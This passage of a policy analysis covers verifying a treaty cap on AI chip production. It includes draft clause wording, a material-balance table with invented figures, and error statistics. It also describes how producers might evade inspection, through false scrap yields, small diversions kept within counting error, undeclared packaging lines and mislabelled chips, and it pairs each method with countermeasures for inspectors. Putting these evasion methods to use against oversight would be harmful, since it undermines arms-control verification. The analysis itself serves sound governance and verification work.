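- **Existing stocks.** Old dies and memory should count when someone packages them, since a stockpile like Huawei's can supply years of production. Finished chips that predate the agreement shouldn't use up the quota, but their owners should register them by a deadline.

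Negotiators also need a way to update the rule. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, and either council member can veto them. The body's director can change some limits immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, but that power covers training runs, cluster sizes and restricted research, not chip production. If each new chip's weight needed approval, a country whose company had just designed a much faster chip could block the update. A formula in the treaty would avoid this by setting each chip's weight from its measured speed. The council would then have to agree only on the yearly total.

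The following sample wording puts these choices together. Square brackets mark numbers for negotiation.

> 1. In each calendar year, no Party shall produce AI chips with a combined rating above its share in Annex A.
> 2. "AI chip" means any package that contains a logic die and has a rating of at least [0.1] H100-equivalents, whatever its memory, packaging method or intended use.
> 3. A chip's rating is its dense arithmetic rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number and divided by 15,824. The rating uses the number format of 8 bits or more that gives the highest result, and includes unused circuits unless the producer has permanently disabled them.
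> 4. A Party produces an AI chip when a package on its territory first passes its final test, leaves the declared packaging and test plants, or reaches [90] days after assembly, whichever comes first.
> 5. A failed package counts as zero once inspectors have confirmed that it failed and witnessed its destruction. Samples count in full.
> 6. The origin and age of a chip's parts do not affect the count. Each Party shall declare its stocks of logic dies, HBM, unfinished packages and finished AI chips within [30] days of joining.
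> 7. The company that performs the final test shall declare the identity, model and rating of every AI chip within [14] days of the end of each quarter. The designer and the packager shall each submit a separate declaration.
> 8. Until the Technical Body has tested a new model, each chip counts at [twice] the rating that its designer declares.

Clause 8 gives designers a reason to submit new chips for testing early. Clause 7 requires an "identity" because an ordinary serial number is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart describe two stronger options. One is a secret digital key inside the chip, and the other is a "physical unclonable function", which identifies the chip by tiny manufacturing differences.

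### Balancing the books

A declaration of finished packages is only as good as the producer's honesty, so inspectors need something to compare it with. Nuclear inspectors use material balance accounting. For each plant and each period, they calculate:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The answer should be zero, but a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or liquid rarely gets exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the result is too far from zero for these causes to explain. Dies and memory stacks are separate objects, so they should be easier to count exactly, though clerks can still miscount them or enter a delivery in the wrong quarter.

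The table applies the method to one quarter at an imaginary packaging plant, using invented numbers. The plant makes a single model with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. For loose parts, "shipments" means parts the plant sent to its own packaging line. For packages, "receipts" means packages it started to assemble.

| Invented figures for one quarter | Loose logic dies | Loose HBM stacks | Packages |
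|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| + Receipts | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 480,000 |
| − Shipments | 960,000 | 3,840,000 | 440,000 |
| − Recorded losses | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| − Closing stock | 200,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| = Unaccounted for | 30,000 | 120,000 | 0 |

The package account balances, so an inspector who checked only finished chips would find nothing wrong. But 30,000 of the million dies that arrived, or 3%, are missing, which is enough for 15,000 two-die chips. The missing memory is also enough for exactly 15,000 chips, at eight stacks each. Two separate errors would be unlikely to match like this, and undeclared packaging would explain both shortages.

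If the chips were B200s and none failed, they would equal about 34,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't confidently rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of this size might escape notice once built.

The inspector can draw this conclusion only if the counts are accurate. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the balance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each line. With an error of 0.5% in every line of the die account, the typical error would be about 7,000 dies, and a gap of 30,000 would be more than four times that. At 1% the typical error would be 14,000, and the gap would still look suspicious. At 3% it would be 42,000, and the inspector could not tell missing dies from bookkeeping errors.

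A careful cheat would take less. If counts are accurate to 1%, someone who removed 10,000 dies a quarter would stay within the normal error every time. But random errors partly cancel over time, so after two years 80,000 dies would be missing against a typical combined error of only about 40,000. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total as well as checking each quarter.

The agreement should specify what happens after a gap is found, because a gap isn't proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the suspect's computing clusters. For some unclear results at nuclear plants, the IAEA orders a new physical inventory, which it describes as "time consuming and costly". At a chip packager, a new inventory could mean stopping the line while inspectors count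 every loose die and stack.

### Why outside estimates are not accurate enough

The errors in public estimates of chip production are much too large for this method. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output differ by 4% to 13% a quarter, or 15,000 to 32,000 wafers, and by 93,000 wafers over 2025. The 30,000 dies in the example would need only about 830 wafers at the B200's central yields.

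The two estimates could also be wrong in the same direction, so their difference doesn't show how far either is from the truth. Epoch AI's figures depend on an assumed price of $17,000 to $22,000 per 3 nm wafer. That range alone would put TSMC's output for the last quarter of 2025 between about 364,000 and 471,000 wafers.

Sales figures are more precise, but they leave out chips that have been made and not yet sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports. That is about 16% of the number of chips Nvidia sold that year, and none of them would have counted toward a cap on sales in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter, based on when its factories moved to newer chips.

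Counting sales can also put chips in the wrong period, as with AMD's MI308X. AMD wrote down $800 million of these chips in the second quarter of 2025 because of export controls, then reversed $360 million of the write-down in the fourth quarter when it received licences and sold some of them. Epoch AI assumes that AMD had built the whole batch by around the start of 2025. If so, a sales count would have recorded the chips sold in the fourth quarter nearly a year late.

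The delay between production and sale matters most for the purpose MIRI's draft gives for a cap. If the cap limited sales, a country planning to leave the agreement could build any number of chips, store them unsold and start using them the day it left.

Inspectors with access to the plants could avoid most of these problems. They could read wafer shipments from TSMC's records instead of estimating them from revenue, and count unfinished chips on the line. Epoch AI now has to guess that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished inventory has reached packaging, with a plausible range of 55% to 82%. It also takes its inventory figure for the end of 2025 from accounts dated January 26, nearly four weeks after the year ended.

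An inspectorate could count stocks at every plant at the same time, including parts in transit. Otherwise a company with a shortage at one plant could borrow dies from another until the inspectors left.

### How cheating would show up

The IAEA asks whether a declaration is "correct" and whether it is "complete", as Baker and colleagues explain. Checking declarations against each other mostly tests whether the declared plants' figures are correct. Undeclared plants have no figures to check, so finding them takes other evidence.

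**False yields.** The easiest way to hide the missing parts in the example would be to record them as scrap. If the plant reported losses of 40,000 dies instead of 10,000 and 160,000 stacks instead of 40,000, the die and stack accounts would both balance. But its scrap store would be 30,000 dies short unless the plant added worthless silicon or claimed to have already destroyed the dies. Retesting the scrap and requiring witnesses when it is destroyed would expose both tricks.

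A sudden rise in losses would also be suspicious on a mature process such as CoWoS-S, for which Epoch AI assumes packaging yields of 95–99%. It would be less suspicious for a new product, because its yields are low at first.

**Undeclared plants.** Koopmanschap and Barten argue that frontier AI chips can't currently be made covertly because the fabs are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Scher and Thiergart also judge that a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build. Both conclusions seem right for leading-edge fabs but less so for packaging lines, which are easier to hide and could package dies stolen from a declared fab.

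Koopmanschap and Barten add that their claim gets weaker as compute thresholds fall. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build a dangerous model, so an agreement would have to control smaller clusters. A cheat could then succeed with a smaller, simpler fab. At the B200's central yields, about 300 wafers, roughly one day's output for a fab that makes 10,000 a month, supply 10,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and half a wafer could supply that many. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect a covert fab to be easier to find than the small data centres its chips would go into.

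Inspectors could also find chips from an undeclared plant later, in a data centre, with no entry in the production register. At first, they would often be unable to tell these from old chips that someone had failed to declare. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, 4.5 million have no named owner in its data, including 1.12 million that it attributes to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Telling the two apart would get easier over time, because an unregistered chip of a model introduced after the agreement could not be an old one.

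A company could register an AI chip as a server processor or a networking chip. The physical counts would still balance because only the label would be false. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that fabs see a lot of each customer's design and that experts can infer a chip's performance from the design or by taking a finished chip apart. Designers also depend on software from a few companies, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and on a fab's "process design kit", the technical files they need to design for its process. The software company or the fab could report a customer whose work didn't match its declared product.

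At the final test, inspectors could pick packages at random and run them at full speed. If 1% of the packages declared as server processors were AI chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A speed test alone might not expose it, because the designer could use software to keep the chip slow until after delivery. Inspectors would also need to open some of the packages and look for large blocks of matrix-multiplication circuits. Finding HBM would be another strong clue that a package is an AI chip, but its absence would prove little.

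**Parts moved between countries.** Dies can go missing between a fab in one country and a packager in another, even if both plants keep accurate books. Suppose the fab in the example shipped 1,030,000 dies and the packager received a million. Each plant's account could balance, so only comparing the two would reveal the loss. The inspectorate has to match every shipment with a receipt, which requires both countries to report in the same format. Some shipments will be in transit when a quarter ends, so the inspectorate should follow them into the next quarter before treating them as missing.

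Arms control inspectors have sometimes watched factory gates instead. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry such a missile and sometimes X-ray them. Gate checks would work badly for chips, because the 30,000 missing dies and 120,000 missing stacks would take up about 30 litres without their trays and fit in a suitcase.

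Checking goods after they leave is difficult too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes on-site inspections as effective but expensive, and warns that companies could stage remote video inspections or fake them with AI. Another method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to trusted servers. This gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored, and it couldn't work for loose dies and memory, which have no power. Sealed containers and matched records would have to cover shipping and storage.

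### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers guard their yields closely because a yield reveals what a chip costs to make and how well a new process is working. They could reasonably object that the checks above would expose this information to governments and perhaps to competitors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave commercial barriers out of their analysis and warn that such barriers may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

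A package-based rule weakens the objection, since the official count doesn't require anyone to know the yield. But the checks on dies still reveal it to inspectors. An inspector who knows that a wafer holds 60 dies and that 36 of them were good can work out that the yield is 60%.

The usual answer in arms control is managed access, in which inspectors enter a site but the host controls what they see. Harack and colleagues give examples from nuclear weapons inspections, where hosts have limited inspectors' access to some areas, covered sensitive objects and let them weigh or measure an item without looking at it directly. The rules can become very long, as in the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which had a 500-page verification protocol.

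At a fab, staff could cover control screens and let inspectors count sealed wafer carriers without opening them. Inspectors could weigh scrap and choose rejected dies for retesting on a machine that showed only "pass" or "fail". The plant could enter its figures into an agreed program that reported only whether the account balanced to within 1%. Baker and colleagues describe hardware that could run such a program without revealing the data to either side, though they expect hackers could break into current versions.

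These methods would still leave the yield unverified. The program could confirm that the figures added up, but not that they were true. Inspectors who couldn't see the yield couldn't judge whether the losses were plausible. The producer would also set the standard for a pass, so a die marked "fail" might still be usable.

Disclosing a range instead of an exact yield would leave many dies unaccounted for. If a fab disclosed only that its yield was between 55% and 65%, the output of wafers that should produce a million good dies at 60% could vary by about 167,000 dies, enough for 83,000 two-die chips. To find a diversion as small as the one in the example, inspectors would need the exact number of good dies at the fab's test floor, even if they had to keep it secret from their own governments.
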